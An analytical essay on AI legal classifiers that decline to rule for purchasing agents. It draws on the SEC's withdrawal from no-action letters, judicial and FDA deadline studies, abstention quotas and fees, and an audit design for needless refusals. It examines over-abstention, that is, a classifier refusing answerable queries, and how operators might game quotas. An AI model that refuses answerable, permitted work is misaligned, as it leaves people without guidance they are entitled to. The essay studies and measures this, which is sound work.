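An agent who has to decide without a ruling must guess what is permitted. Uncertainty about a rule can make people less careful as well as more careful. The usual source for this finding is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). An earlier version of the analysis, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the model.

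Suppose the purchasing agent can choose how much data to give the supplier. If a court finds that the retailer shared too much, the retailer must pay for all the harm to its customers. The figures are again invented.

| What the supplier receives | Gain to the retailer | Harm to customers | Retailer's result under a clear rule | Result if the chance of liability is 10%, 50% and 95% | Result if the chance is 20% for every plan |
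|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 90 | 50 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Address and phone number | 110 | 60 | 110 | 80 | 98 |
| Address, phone number and daily routine | 118 | 80 | 38 | 42 | 102 |

Sharing the address and phone number is best overall, because the gain exceeds the harm by 50, compared with 40 for the address alone and 38 if the daily routine is shared too. If a clear rule permits sharing the phone number but not the daily routine, the retailer shares the address and phone number. If the retailer doesn't know how a court would rule, and each further item makes liability much more likely, it does better to share only the address. If the chance of liability is 20% whatever it shares, holding items back doesn't protect it, so it shares everything.

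The mathematics separates the two effects. Let x be the amount of data shared, L(x) the harm and F(x) the chance of liability. The retailer's expected result is its gain minus F × L. At the amount that is best overall, the extra gain from sharing slightly more equals the extra harm, L′. Sharing slightly more therefore changes the retailer's expected result by

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where F′ is the increase in the chance of liability. The first term pushes towards sharing too much, because the retailer gets all the extra gain but may never pay for the extra harm. The second term pushes towards sharing too little, because going further raises the chance of having to pay for the whole harm, including the part that a more modest plan would have caused anyway. If courts charged only for the harm beyond what the rule allowed, the second term would disappear and uncertainty could only make the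 retailer too bold. None of this requires a fear of risk. Calfee and Craswell assume that everyone simply maximises the expected result.

One abstention can therefore have opposite effects on two agents. A large retailer whose privacy regulator watches it closely may match the fifth column, and its agent will share too little. A small web shop that no regulator has ever contacted is closer to the last column, and its agent will share too much. A definite ruling would help both if the shop expected someone to enforce it.

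Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that well-advised corporations lobby for clear standards and will even accept less favourable rules to get them. They say this is because greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to disapprove, and a firm can recover only a little of the resulting loss by adjusting its conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the paper (2017) adds the condition that enforcers are more likely to pursue larger deviations from the rule. By the same logic, some retailers would prefer "forbidden" to "no ruling", because their agents could then at least get on with the depot plan.

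### When others cannot tell what to punish

A ruling is also useful to people who never asked for it. As Hadfield argues, people can enforce a rule together only if they agree on what to punish. Suppose the retailer receives "no ruling" and sends the details anyway. A consumer group may call this a breach while the trade association calls it normal practice. A customer who is considering leaving in protest cannot tell whether anyone else will. If a classifier that everybody consulted had answered "forbidden", the critics could have acted together. If it had answered "permitted", most of them would probably have left the retailer alone.

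Until recently, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provided a common reference point in disputes over shareholder proposals. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders have a proposal included in the material a company sends out before its annual meeting, so that all shareholders can vote on it. The company may leave a proposal out on certain grounds, for example that it concerns ordinary business. A company that wanted to do so usually asked the staff for a no-action letter. *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026) reports that companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting all accepted the staff's answers, although they were not binding. A company with a letter did not have to worry that leaving a proposal out would harm its reputation, even if some investors would have liked to vote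 on it.

### The securities regulator stops ruling

On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they would no longer give their views on these requests during the season that ran to the end of September 2026, except when a company argued that a proposal was not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. On any other ground, a company could still get a letter if it stated without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for leaving the proposal out. The letter would say that, "based solely" on this statement, the staff would not object.

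Such a letter is not really a ruling. Goldberg, Hooper and Kisner explain in *SEC Staff Narrows Review of Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* that the staff would not assess whether the company's statement was adequate. A classifier that worked this way would answer "permitted" to any agent that said its own plan was reasonable. Its coverage would be close to 100%, but its answers would contain no information about the plan.

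On August 14, 2026, the staff ended these letters too, along with the exception for state law. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* gives two reasons: the staff need their time to review companies' filings, including some that the law requires them to review, and plenty of guidance already exists. In September the SEC proposed abolishing the rule itself. Its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's powers, and SEC chairman Atkins's *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* (2026) says that states should decide such matters. Fear of blame for wrong rulings is not among the stated reasons, so the episode is evidence about the effects of abstention, not its cause.

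The fullest counts for the season come from Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a law firm's review:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 802 | 640 |
| Requests or notices to exclude a proposal | 378 | 179 |
| Requests that the staff turned down | 89 | 0 |
| Exclusions with a favourable staff letter, or with no staff view | 201 | 166 |
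| These exclusions as a share of all proposals | 25% | 26% |
| Share of all proposals that went to a vote | 55% | 61% |

In 2025, SEC staff turned down 31% of the requests to exclude shareholder proposals that they answered. After the staff stopped ruling, companies tried to exclude less than half as many proposals as before, and the share they excluded hardly changed, although some investors had feared it would rise sharply. Other counts of that share differ slightly. *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review* (Morrison, 2026) gives a rise from 22% to 24%, while *SEC Staff Will No Longer Issue No-Action Guidance* (Diamond, Donahue and Young, 2026) cites a fall from 24% to 22%.

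Diamond and colleagues conclude that the market could police itself. The SEC's chairman reached a similar conclusion, according to Morrison's *SEC Discontinues Rule 14a-8 No-Action Responses Entirely*. They may be right about the total, but a stable total can hide differences between companies, and there are signs that some are too cautious and others not cautious enough.

Gerber and Gim, lawyers who advise companies, report that many companies included proposals they had reasonable arguments for excluding. Most of these proposals were likely to lose the vote anyway, so excluding them was not worth the risk of a lawsuit. Goldberg and colleagues had predicted this in November 2025, reasoning that companies would feel they had no safe option left.

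The main source for signs of too little caution is a report by the Shareholder Rights Group, which campaigns for shareholders' right to make proposals. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty* summarises it. About 64% of exclusions on the "ordinary business" ground concerned proposals that earlier staff decisions did not clearly settle, and about 22% appeared to contradict those decisions. These figures rest on an advocate's judgements, and nobody knows how the staff would have ruled. Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season* (2026) notes that many of the unsettled cases involved new subjects such as immigration policy. Without rulings, the next company to receive a proposal on immigration will have no precedent either.

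Companies were also selective about whose proposals they excluded. *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at one prolific individual, John Chevedden, nearly doubled. Chevedden's proposals may have been weaker, but institutions can also better afford to sue. When the staff ruled, a shareholder could get an independent view of the merits without going to court.

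Shareholders challenged six of the season's 166 exclusions in court. That is a small share, but Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* counts fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years. Three companies settled quickly. AT&T and PepsiCo agreed to include the proposals, and Axon, which makes police equipment, agreed to publish details of its political spending for five years. In the other three cases, judges refused to order Chubb and UnitedHealth to include proposals but ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include one on deforestation. All three decisions depended on the "ordinary business" ground, and Gerber and Gim expect that small differences in facts or wording may produce different results. Courts are therefore replacing the staff's rulings slowly and at much greater cost.

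Other investors showed little sign of punishing the companies. A coalition of religious and socially responsible investors published a list of about 20 companies that it accused of using weak arguments. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on voting, recommended a vote against one director because the company had not explained its exclusion, then withdrew the recommendation when the company did so. Gerber and Gim looked at about 100 directors who chaired the responsible board committees and found that the vast majority received more than 90% of the vote. This could be because investors no longer shared a judgement about which exclusions were wrong, because most exclusions were justified, or because few investors cared, and the figures don't show which.

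The season was a mild test in some ways, because companies could draw on decades of earlier staff decisions and could still get a letter of sorts until August. Users of a new advisory classifier that declined to rule would have no such archive. Other changes also affected the season. Holt and colleagues point out that one shareholder who had attracted 44 exclusion notices in 2025 submitted nothing in 2026, although this explains only part of the fall of about 200 notices.

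### Gaps that agents know about in advance

An operator can make abstention predictable by publishing a list of subjects on which its classifier won't rule, as the IRS does with its no-rule list. The retailer can then arrange for a lawyer in advance, choose a supplier that doesn't need the data, or look for a classifier that covers the subject, and its agent doesn't waste time preparing a query. When the classifier abstains case by case, the agent finds out only after it has made a plan, and perhaps after it has promised the supplier an answer.

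*DelegationBench* offers some indirect support for this reply. When the right decision followed from a written rule, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time. An instruction such as "for questions about foreign tax, always ask the legal department" is a rule of this kind, so agents could probably follow it. But agents need to know both the topic and what to do. If a published list gives only the topics on which the classifier will not rule, each agent has to decide for itself what to do, and the models differed widely in such decisions.

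Announcing a gap makes the classifier's behaviour predictable, but agents mostly want to predict how courts, regulators and customers will react to their own behaviour. After the SEC's withdrawal in November 2025, every company knew that the staff would give no view on most grounds. Companies still didn't know whether a shareholder would sue, what a judge would decide or how investors would vote. Holt and colleagues conclude that a proposal's path to the ballot became less predictable.

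The SEC's announcement also applied to requests already waiting for an answer. Gibson Dunn counts 32 requests from before the announcement. Those companies had prepared their arguments expecting a reply, so for them the effect was much the same as an unannounced abstention.

A published area of abstention covers every plan on its subject, so it implies nothing about any particular one. An unexpected "no ruling" is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a fact is missing, that the law is unsettled or that the operator has quietly raised its threshold. Unless the classifier gives its reason, the agent may take the answer as a hint that the plan is forbidden, or submit variants until one is permitted.

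The advantage of case-by-case abstention is that the classifier can still answer the easy questions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents ask 100 questions a month about health data, and that a missing ruling costs $200 if they could plan for it and $500 if they could not. Closing the whole subject, which agents can plan for, costs $20,000 a month. If the classifier would abstain on 20 of the questions, leaving the subject open costs $10,000, plus whatever harm its wrong rulings do. Ignoring that harm, closing the subject is cheaper only if the classifier would abstain on more than 40 of the 100.

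An operator that wants to avoid blame has a reason to draw its no-ruling areas too broadly, because it bears little of the $200 or the $500 and a closed subject can never produce a wrong ruling. If the list excludes "sensitive data" without defining it, agents will not know whether a customer's delivery times are covered, and a published gap will be little better than an unannounced one. But if the list precisely excludes health data, a retailer whose default is to go ahead without a ruling could add a trivial item of it to a doubtful plan to prevent the classifier from forbidding the plan.

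## Quotas, fees and deadlines

A regulator or trade association could make an operator rule more often by limiting its abstentions or by charging for them. Either method produces the best result in the invented example of 1,000 queries. But a quota can fail when the queries get harder, and a fee may cost the operator so much that it closes the service. Governments have put similar pressure on judges and drug regulators, and there is some evidence that this made their decisions worse.

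### A limit on abstentions

An abstention quota is an upper limit on the share of queries that a classifier may decline. A quota of 8% requires coverage of at least 92%. To use the quota well, the operator ranks the queries by confidence and declines only those ranked lowest.

In the example, a quota of 8% allows 80 abstentions. The operator would like to decline 400 queries, but it declines only the 80 with a confidence of 0.60, because it expects to lose most from ruling on those, and it rules on the rest. The value to society rises from 328 units to 544, the highest possible. Whoever sets the quota needs to know how many queries are too uncertain to answer, but not how much the operator fears lawsuits.

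That number can change. Suppose a new privacy law takes effect, and the next 1,000 queries consist of 400 at a confidence of 0.98, 180 at 0.90, 120 at 0.80 and 300 at 0.60. The quota still allows only 80 abstentions, so the classifier has to rule on 220 of the queries at 0.60. To society, each of these rulings is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units, while an abstention is worth −0.5. Each forced ruling is therefore 0.9 units worse than abstaining, and the 220 rulings together lose 198 units.

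The best possible result is now 250 units, but the quota yields only 52. Without a quota, the operator would decline 600 queries, and the result would also be 52. The harm the quota does at 0.60 exactly cancels its benefit at 0.90 and 0.80.

Queries also arrive one at a time, so the operator cannot rank a month's queries before answering them and has to set a threshold based on earlier months. If it kept its threshold at 0.75 after the new law, it would decline three queries in ten and use up its 80 abstentions after about 267 queries, roughly a week into the month. It would then have to rule on every query for the rest of the month. The same question could get "no ruling" on the 5th and "permitted" on the 20th. Applying the quota to the latest 1,000 queries would remove the monthly restart, but the operator would still have to rule whenever the quota was used up.

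Some operators could not meet a stricter quota just by lowering a threshold. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter added to a model trained to abstain can only reduce the model's coverage further. These operators would have to retrain or replace the model.

### A charge for each abstention

A fee adds to what the operator loses from each abstention. In the mathematics of abstention, as Mao and colleagues note, this cost implicitly controls how often a system abstains. With a fee, the operator's threshold becomes

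(10 − 0.05 − fee) / (10 + 0.2)

For this to equal society's threshold of 0.75, the numerator must be 7.65, so the fee must be 2.30 units.

On the original queries, the fee has the same effect as the 8% quota. After the new law, the operator still rules on everything at 0.80 or above and declines all 300 queries at 0.60, because the fee charges for abstaining but doesn't limit the number of abstentions. The table also shows what would happen if the operator could never abstain.

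| Rule | Society, original queries | Operator, original queries | Society, harder queries | Operator, harder queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses freely | 328 | −22 | 52 | −32 |
| Quota of 8% | 544 | −391 | 52 | −1,228 |
| Fee of 2.30 | 544 | −575 | 250 | −1,075 |
| No abstentions allowed | 472 | −698 | −20 | −1,534 |

The improvement leaves the operator much worse off. On the original queries, it gains 864 × 0.2 = 172.8 units from right rulings and loses 56 × 10 = 560 from wrong ones. It also loses 2.35 units on each of the 80 abstentions, or 188 in total. Its net result falls from −22 to about −575. If subscriptions brought in another 100 units, the operator would go from earning 78 to losing 475, and it might close the service. All 1,000 queries would then go without a ruling, a loss to society of 500 units.

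One remedy is to pay the fees back as a reward for each ruling, right or wrong. The fees come to 80 × 2.30 = 184 units, or 0.20 for each of the 920 rulings. But like the fee for abstaining, the reward encourages the operator to rule, so together they would lower its threshold to 0.73. A fee of about 2.12 and a reward of about 0.18 would keep the threshold at 0.75, and total rewards would still equal total fees.

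The operator's result would then be −391, the same as under the quota. That is 369 units worse than when it chose freely, because it gives more rulings and is liable for more mistakes. Someone would have to pay it the difference, but its users gain only 216 units from the extra rulings, so they would not willingly pay that much unless they also received much of the damages.

If there are several operators, repaying the fees could drive some of them out of difficult subjects. Suppose one operator receives the original queries and another receives harder ones, and both use a threshold of 0.75. To break even, a shared fund would charge about 1.86 units per abstention and pay about 0.44 per ruling. The second operator would lose about 253 units to the first, even though both made the right decision every time. A separate fund for each subject would avoid this.

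To choose the fee, a regulator must estimate the operator's liability. If a wrong ruling cost the operator 5 units instead of 10, a fee of 2.30 would lower its confidence threshold to about 0.51, and it would rule on the queries at 0.60. If a wrong ruling cost it 20 units, its threshold would be about 0.87, and it would still decline the queries at 0.80. The regulator could start with a low fee and raise it while watching which queries the operator declines, but this only works if the operator records its confidence honestly.

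To work, a fee must also change how often the system declines to rule. If an outside filter decides when the system answers, the operator can lower the filter's threshold. If the operator relies on training instead, a penalty for abstaining may not have the expected effect. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining instead of a reward of 0.5, the share of questions it answered in one set fell from 45.5% to 38.2%.

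### How operators could get round the rules

The simplest way to meet a quota is to add easy queries. An operator that wants to keep declining 400 queries can stay within an 8% limit if it receives 5,000 queries instead of 1,000. It could encourage retailers to have their agents check trivial actions, such as whether they may print a packing slip, and software could generate the extra 4,000 queries in minutes. A fee alone doesn't create this incentive, since easy queries don't reduce the number of abstentions. Repaying the fees for each ruling restores it, because every trivial query then earns a reward.

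Separate quotas for each subject make padding harder, since an operator cannot offset abstentions on customer data with answers about packing slips. They also allow for differences in difficulty between subjects. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for accuracy and used with a filter answered 72.7% of one set of trivia questions and got 17.6% of those answers wrong. On a set of more obscure facts, it answered only 19.7% of the questions and got 29% of those answers wrong. A single quota for both sets would force more answers on the obscure facts, where the model was less reliable. An operator could still pad within a subject, so the regulator should count repeated queries once and exclude any that the operator generated itself.

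An operator can also give a ruling that decides nothing, such as "permitted, provided that the transfer complies with privacy law". The agent asked because it could not determine whether the transfer complied. A condition is useful if the agent can check it, for example "permitted if the supplier deletes the addresses within 30 days". A regulator could give a sample of conditional rulings, with the facts of each query, to an independent reader or another model and ask whether the agent may act in each case. If the reader or model cannot tell, the ruling should count as an abstention.

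Answering "forbidden" when in doubt is more harmful than a vague ruling, and a fee can encourage it. If the operator loses only 1 unit for a wrong prohibition but 2.35 for an abstention, it would never abstain, because even a prohibition certain to be wrong loses it less. With its other values unchanged, it would permit a plan only when it was at least 89.5% sure the plan was permitted, and forbid the rest. The regulator therefore has to penalize wrong prohibitions as well. It could send the classifier test queries about plans known to be permitted, check a sample of real prohibitions, and investigate if the share of "forbidden" answers jumps after a quota or fee begins.

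Operators can keep hard questions from being counted. A classifier might keep requesting documents until the agent gives up, or a sales team might advise retailers not to submit questions about health data. The operator could also move difficult subjects into a no-ruling area if the quota didn't cover such areas. To prevent this, the regulator can count every query from the moment an agent submits it, and treat a request for facts that never leads to a ruling as an abstention unless the missing fact was needed for a ruling. It should also publish the number of queries on each subject, so that a sudden fall is visible, and report the no-ruling areas separately.

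### Judges who must meet a target

Croatian judges work under something close to a quota. The justice ministry assigns points to each type of case, with more for complex cases, and tells judges how many points to earn in a year. Court presidents check progress every month, and a judge who repeatedly earns less than 80% of the target can lose the job.

Chen and Nagarathinam, in *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, examined about 4.1 million civil and commercial cases decided between 2010 and 2016. On the last day of a typical month, courts closed about twice as many cases as on an average day. Near the end of the month, judges also decided cases sooner after the final hearing. Parties were about 9% more likely to appeal decisions made in the last ten days of the month, an increase of roughly 0.4 percentage points on a base of 4.3%.

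These decisions may have been worse, but an appeal does not prove that a decision was wrong, and the study does not report how many appeals succeeded. Judges might also have chosen different kinds of cases for the end of the month. Chen and Nagarathinam reply that hurried judges would pick easy cases, which should produce fewer appeals. They also found that companies sued in these cases later earned about a third less profit than companies whose cases ended earlier in the month. That effect seems too large for a few rushed days to explain. The cases may have differed in ways the study could not measure, although the companies' profits had not been diverging before the decisions.

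Croatia already uses some of the obvious safeguards. Judges earn more points for complex cases, and their evaluations depend partly on how often higher courts overturn their decisions. Judges still rushed to close cases before the monthly check. Chen and Nagarathinam suggest rolling evaluation periods and a second review of decisions made near the deadline.

An operator might lower a classifier's confidence threshold in the last week of the month to meet a quota, which would make that week's rulings less reliable. The classifier itself would not get tired or skip pages, as a rushed person might. A regulator could look for lowered thresholds by comparing the confidence of rulings at different times of the month.

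### Judges whose delays are public

US federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so pressure on them has to take another form. A 1990 law requires the courts to publish a list twice a year of each judge's motions pending for more than six months and cases more than three years old. A judge who appears on it faces embarrassment but no formal penalty.

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a sample of motions they coded by hand. Judges closed many more cases and decided many more motions in the week before each list. The list shortened the average time for a motion by 10 to 30 days but lengthened the time for motions whose deadline was furthest away. The evidence that judges made more errors was only suggestive.

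*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) compares similar motions under different amounts of pressure. A motion filed just before March 1 can appear on the list about seven months later, while one filed on March 1 can't appear for about thirteen months. A similar cut-off falls at the end of August. Whether a motion is filed just before or just after a cut-off is largely a matter of chance, so a difference in outcomes probably reflects the deadline.

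Judges decided motions for summary judgment, which ask for a ruling without a trial, about 14% faster when they had less time. The average motion took 5.4 months. According to Petkun's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), the share of decisions that appeal courts upheld was 3 or 4 percentage points higher when judges had the extra six months. Later delays in the same cases used up some of the time saved, and Petkun puts the list's total saving at about 4%.

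This is fairly good evidence that faster decisions were somewhat worse, but it isn't conclusive. The difference in how often decisions were upheld was not statistically significant when Petkun compared only motions filed within a week or two of the cut-off. The two groups also differed slightly. For example, the share of prisoners' rights cases was about 2 percentage points lower in the later group.

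Nancy Gertner, a former judge, had been concerned that the list led judges to dismiss cases, according to Jotwell. In her comparison, Petkun found almost no difference in the share of motions that judges granted or denied. The pressure therefore does not seem to have favoured either answer in this setting. An operator that gets less blame for "forbidden" than for "permitted" may behave differently.

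Publishing a list also leaves judges free to miss the deadline. In one patent dispute, a judge took until November 2025 to decide two motions from October 2023, The Denver Gazette reports. A similar measure for classifiers would be to publish each operator's abstention rate without setting a limit. That would put some pressure on operators without forcing them to rule when the law is unclear.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

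The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress introduced fees for drug companies and deadlines for the agency. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing money for staff. The limit was six months for important new drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for others.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. Important drugs still under review were approved at a rate about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Their odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times those of other drugs, and their odds of being withdrawn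 for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the link in *Time Enough for Safety*. They re-ran the analysis after correcting what they describe as clear errors in the data and adding other possible causes, and found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the agency's defenders had a position to protect, as did its critics.

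Such disputes are hard to settle because there are so few cases. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, in corrected figures for an earlier study by Carpenter, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few mistakes in the records can change the result substantially. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said the FDA had missed many too.

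Neither side's figures show whether deadlines led to more rejections. Carpenter and colleagues left out rejected drugs, partly because the FDA's data on them were incomplete. They add that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. A cautious operator under a quota would find "forbidden" an attractive answer for the same reason.

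Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that nearly 19% of drug approvals across the United States, Europe and three Asian countries came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not elsewhere. Patients and doctors reported about 20% more adverse effects from drugs approved in December. Such reports are an imperfect measure of safety because popular drugs attract more of them, but the result for US drugs held after the study adjusted for how widely people used them.

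Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators rush to approve rather than to reject because people judge them by how many drugs they approve, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents. If that is right, publishing how often an operator's system answers "permitted" could push the operator to permit too much. Any published figure should cover both "permitted" and "not permitted" rulings.

Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, quicker approvals might help more patients than they hurt. More adverse effects therefore do not prove that the rush did harm overall. Anyone assessing a quota for classifiers likewise has to count both the right and the wrong rulings it adds.

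The study also proposes a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a busy period get one more review before companies can sell them. An operator could similarly send rulings made only to meet a quota at once if the action is easy to reverse, and check them again first if it is not.

### When silence counts as consent

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. Under the European Union's Services Directive of 2006, a business that applies for a permit to provide a service generally gets it automatically if the authority misses its deadline. Countries can make exceptions to protect the public interest, including the interests of third parties. France adopted a broader rule in 2013. If a public authority doesn't answer a request within two months, the request is now generally treated as granted, whereas before it was treated as refused. There are many exceptions,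 including requests for money.

Silent-approval rules protect applicants from delay, but an application can be approved without any official deciding on it or even reading it, so there is no reasoning to check or appeal against. To find out whether silent approvals are worse, researchers would have to follow the approved projects and compare them with similar ones that officials had examined. There seems to be much less evidence of this kind than about deadlines for judges and drug reviews.

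Treating silence as consent is easier to defend when the authority can still intervene later. In the United States, a company may generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending its plan to the FDA, unless the FDA objects. The FDA can also halt a trial after it has begun, but the company needs explicit approval to sell the drug.

A classifier can answer in seconds, so deadlines would matter mainly for queries that it passes to a human jury or lawyer. If silence counted as consent, an agent could send 10,000 variants of a plan, or many agents could ask at once, and most of the plans would be permitted because the reviewers missed the deadline. This problem is less serious with human applicants. An operator might also prefer to let time run out on a doubtful plan, because it would have made no statement for anyone to sue over. A deadline would have to come with a limit on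 how many queries each retailer could send, and the operator would have to be as responsible for silent permissions as for explicit ones.

### Courts that may not refuse to judge

Article 4 of the French Civil Code of 1804 goes further than any quota. A judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. During the Revolution, judges could refer unclear laws to the legislature and wait for an interpretation, but the Code required them to settle the dispute themselves.

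It is hard to say whether this makes judgments worse, because the rule has applied to all French courts for more than two centuries and there is no obvious comparison group. In the invented example, a complete ban on abstentions gives society 472 units on the original queries, compared with 328 when the operator chooses freely. On the harder queries, the ban gives society −20.

Unlike an advisory classifier, French judges can order the parties to produce evidence and hear arguments from both sides. If a claimant still fails to prove the case, the judge must usually dismiss it under the rules on the burden of proof, and so can give a definite judgment without being certain of the facts. The equivalent for a classifier would often be to answer "forbidden" unless the agent proved that its plan was permitted, which would bring back the problem of too many prohibitions.

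A French judgment also binds only the parties, and Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when deciding a case. If a judge guesses wrong about an unclear statute, a higher court can correct the mistake, and other judges don't have to repeat it. A classifier that gets an unclear rule wrong will probably give the same wrong answer to every agent that queries it.

French law also largely protects judges from being sued personally over a wrong judgment. A judge therefore risks more by refusing to decide than by deciding wrongly, whereas an operator usually risks more by ruling. If a ban on abstentions left the operator's liability unchanged, the operator would have a strong reason to close the service.

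### What an agent should do when time runs out

If no answer comes, the best default depends on how likely the plan is to be permitted and how much a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, passing on customers' details could earn the retailer $1,000 or cost it $4,000. Going ahead by default is then worthwhile only if more than 80% of such unanswered plans are really permitted. The retailer's figures leave out some of the harm to customers, so the threshold should probably be higher.

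An agent needs much less certainty to take an action it can undo. Suppose an order would also earn $1,000, but cancelling it would cost only $200 if it turned out to be forbidden. Placing the order would be worthwhile if more than about 17% of such orders were permitted. But the agent would have to learn of the mistake in time to cancel, so someone must still answer the query after the deadline.

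For an irreversible action, holding back is usually the better default because it leaves the agent free to act later. Once the supplier has copied the customers' addresses, the retailer cannot be sure of getting them all back. If the agent waits, a lawyer can still approve the plan tomorrow. Until then, the agent's record should show "no ruling" rather than "forbidden", because nobody has judged the plan and the agent should not treat similar plans as banned.

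Waiting can have irreversible effects too. If the old supplier's contract ends tonight, the retailer may lose a week of deliveries, and an agent that controls a cooling system may ruin a warehouse of food by doing nothing. In such cases the agent should look for a smaller step that keeps both choices open, such as extending the old contract for a few days or shipping urgent orders through the depot. If there is none, a person should decide, much as Claude Code's auto mode returns to the user after repeated blocks. The retailer has to name that person in advance and make sure someone is available before the contract runs out.

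## Reviewing refusals

A quota or fee applies to every abstention, justified or not. To find the needless ones, someone has to read declined queries and judge whether the classifier could have answered them. A few hundred queries can be enough for a useful estimate if the operator has kept the right records and the reviewers have no reason to favour one result.

### From a declined query to a published rate

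The review starts with the log. Whenever the classifier declines a query, the operator's software should store the query, the rules then in force and a reason code such as "missing fact", "unsettled rule", "outside our authority", "no-ruling area" or "low confidence". It should assign the code at the time, because people who classify replies afterwards can get very different results. Moon reports that, for one language model, one coding method counted 20% of replies as abstentions and another counted 1%. A classifier with three fixed answers avoids most of this problem, but the log should also include the vague rulings and unresolved requests for facts that an operator could use to get round a quota.

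Reason codes give reviewers something to check. If the code is "missing fact", the system should log which fact was missing, so that a reviewer can ask whether it would have changed the answer. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a similar rule at a forensic laboratory. An examiner who finds a comparison inconclusive must explain why in the case record, and a second examiner then agrees or disagrees.

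At the time of each refusal, the software should also store the answer the classifier would have given (the shadow ruling) and the classifier's confidence in it. If the operator reran the query months later instead, it could use a different model or a prompt that produced more hesitant answers. To show that the log hasn't been changed later, the operator could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of it each day.

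The auditor then draws a random sample of cases, because an operator that chose them could leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor counts any missing record in the sample as a needless abstention, so the operator gains nothing by losing it.

Two reviewers who know the rules study each case separately. They decide whether the agent's facts and the rules at the time were enough for a ruling, and if so, what the ruling should have been. They do not see the shadow ruling, each other's answers or what happened later. They work blind because, as Scurich and Albright (2026) explain in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce mistakes instead of catching them. The auditor also mixes in queries on which the classifier did rule, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is hard. A third reviewer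 settles disagreements.

Finally, the auditor compares the reviewers' answers with the shadow rulings and publishes the over-abstention rate with its margin of error. Ravikumar recommends publishing abstention rates next to accuracy for each type of problem. For the furniture retailer's classifier, these types might be packaging, contracts and customer data.

### 40 answerable queries in a sample of 200

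Suppose the classifier declined 4,000 queries in a year, and reviewers find that 40 of a random 200 were answerable. The estimated rate is 20%, or 800 of the 4,000. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor should also publish an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the rate in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.2 and n = 200, it runs from 15.0% to 26.1%, or from about 600 to 1,040 of the 4,000 declined queries. Halving its width would take about four times as many cases.

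*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) uses the same interval for a medical system's false abstentions, and notes that the interval treats cases as independent. Agents' queries are often related. If 30 of the 40 answerable queries concerned one clause of a privacy law, the true uncertainty would be much larger than the interval indicates. The auditor can reduce this problem by grouping near-identical queries before drawing the sample.

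An answerable query is not always one that the classifier should have answered, since its answer might have been wrong. The auditor therefore needs to sort the sample by the classifier's confidence. Suppose the threshold was 95% and the sample looked like this:

| Classifier's confidence | Declined queries | Answerable | Shadow ruling right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| 75% to 90% | 28 | 7 | 5 |
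| Below 75% | 140 | 3 | 1 |

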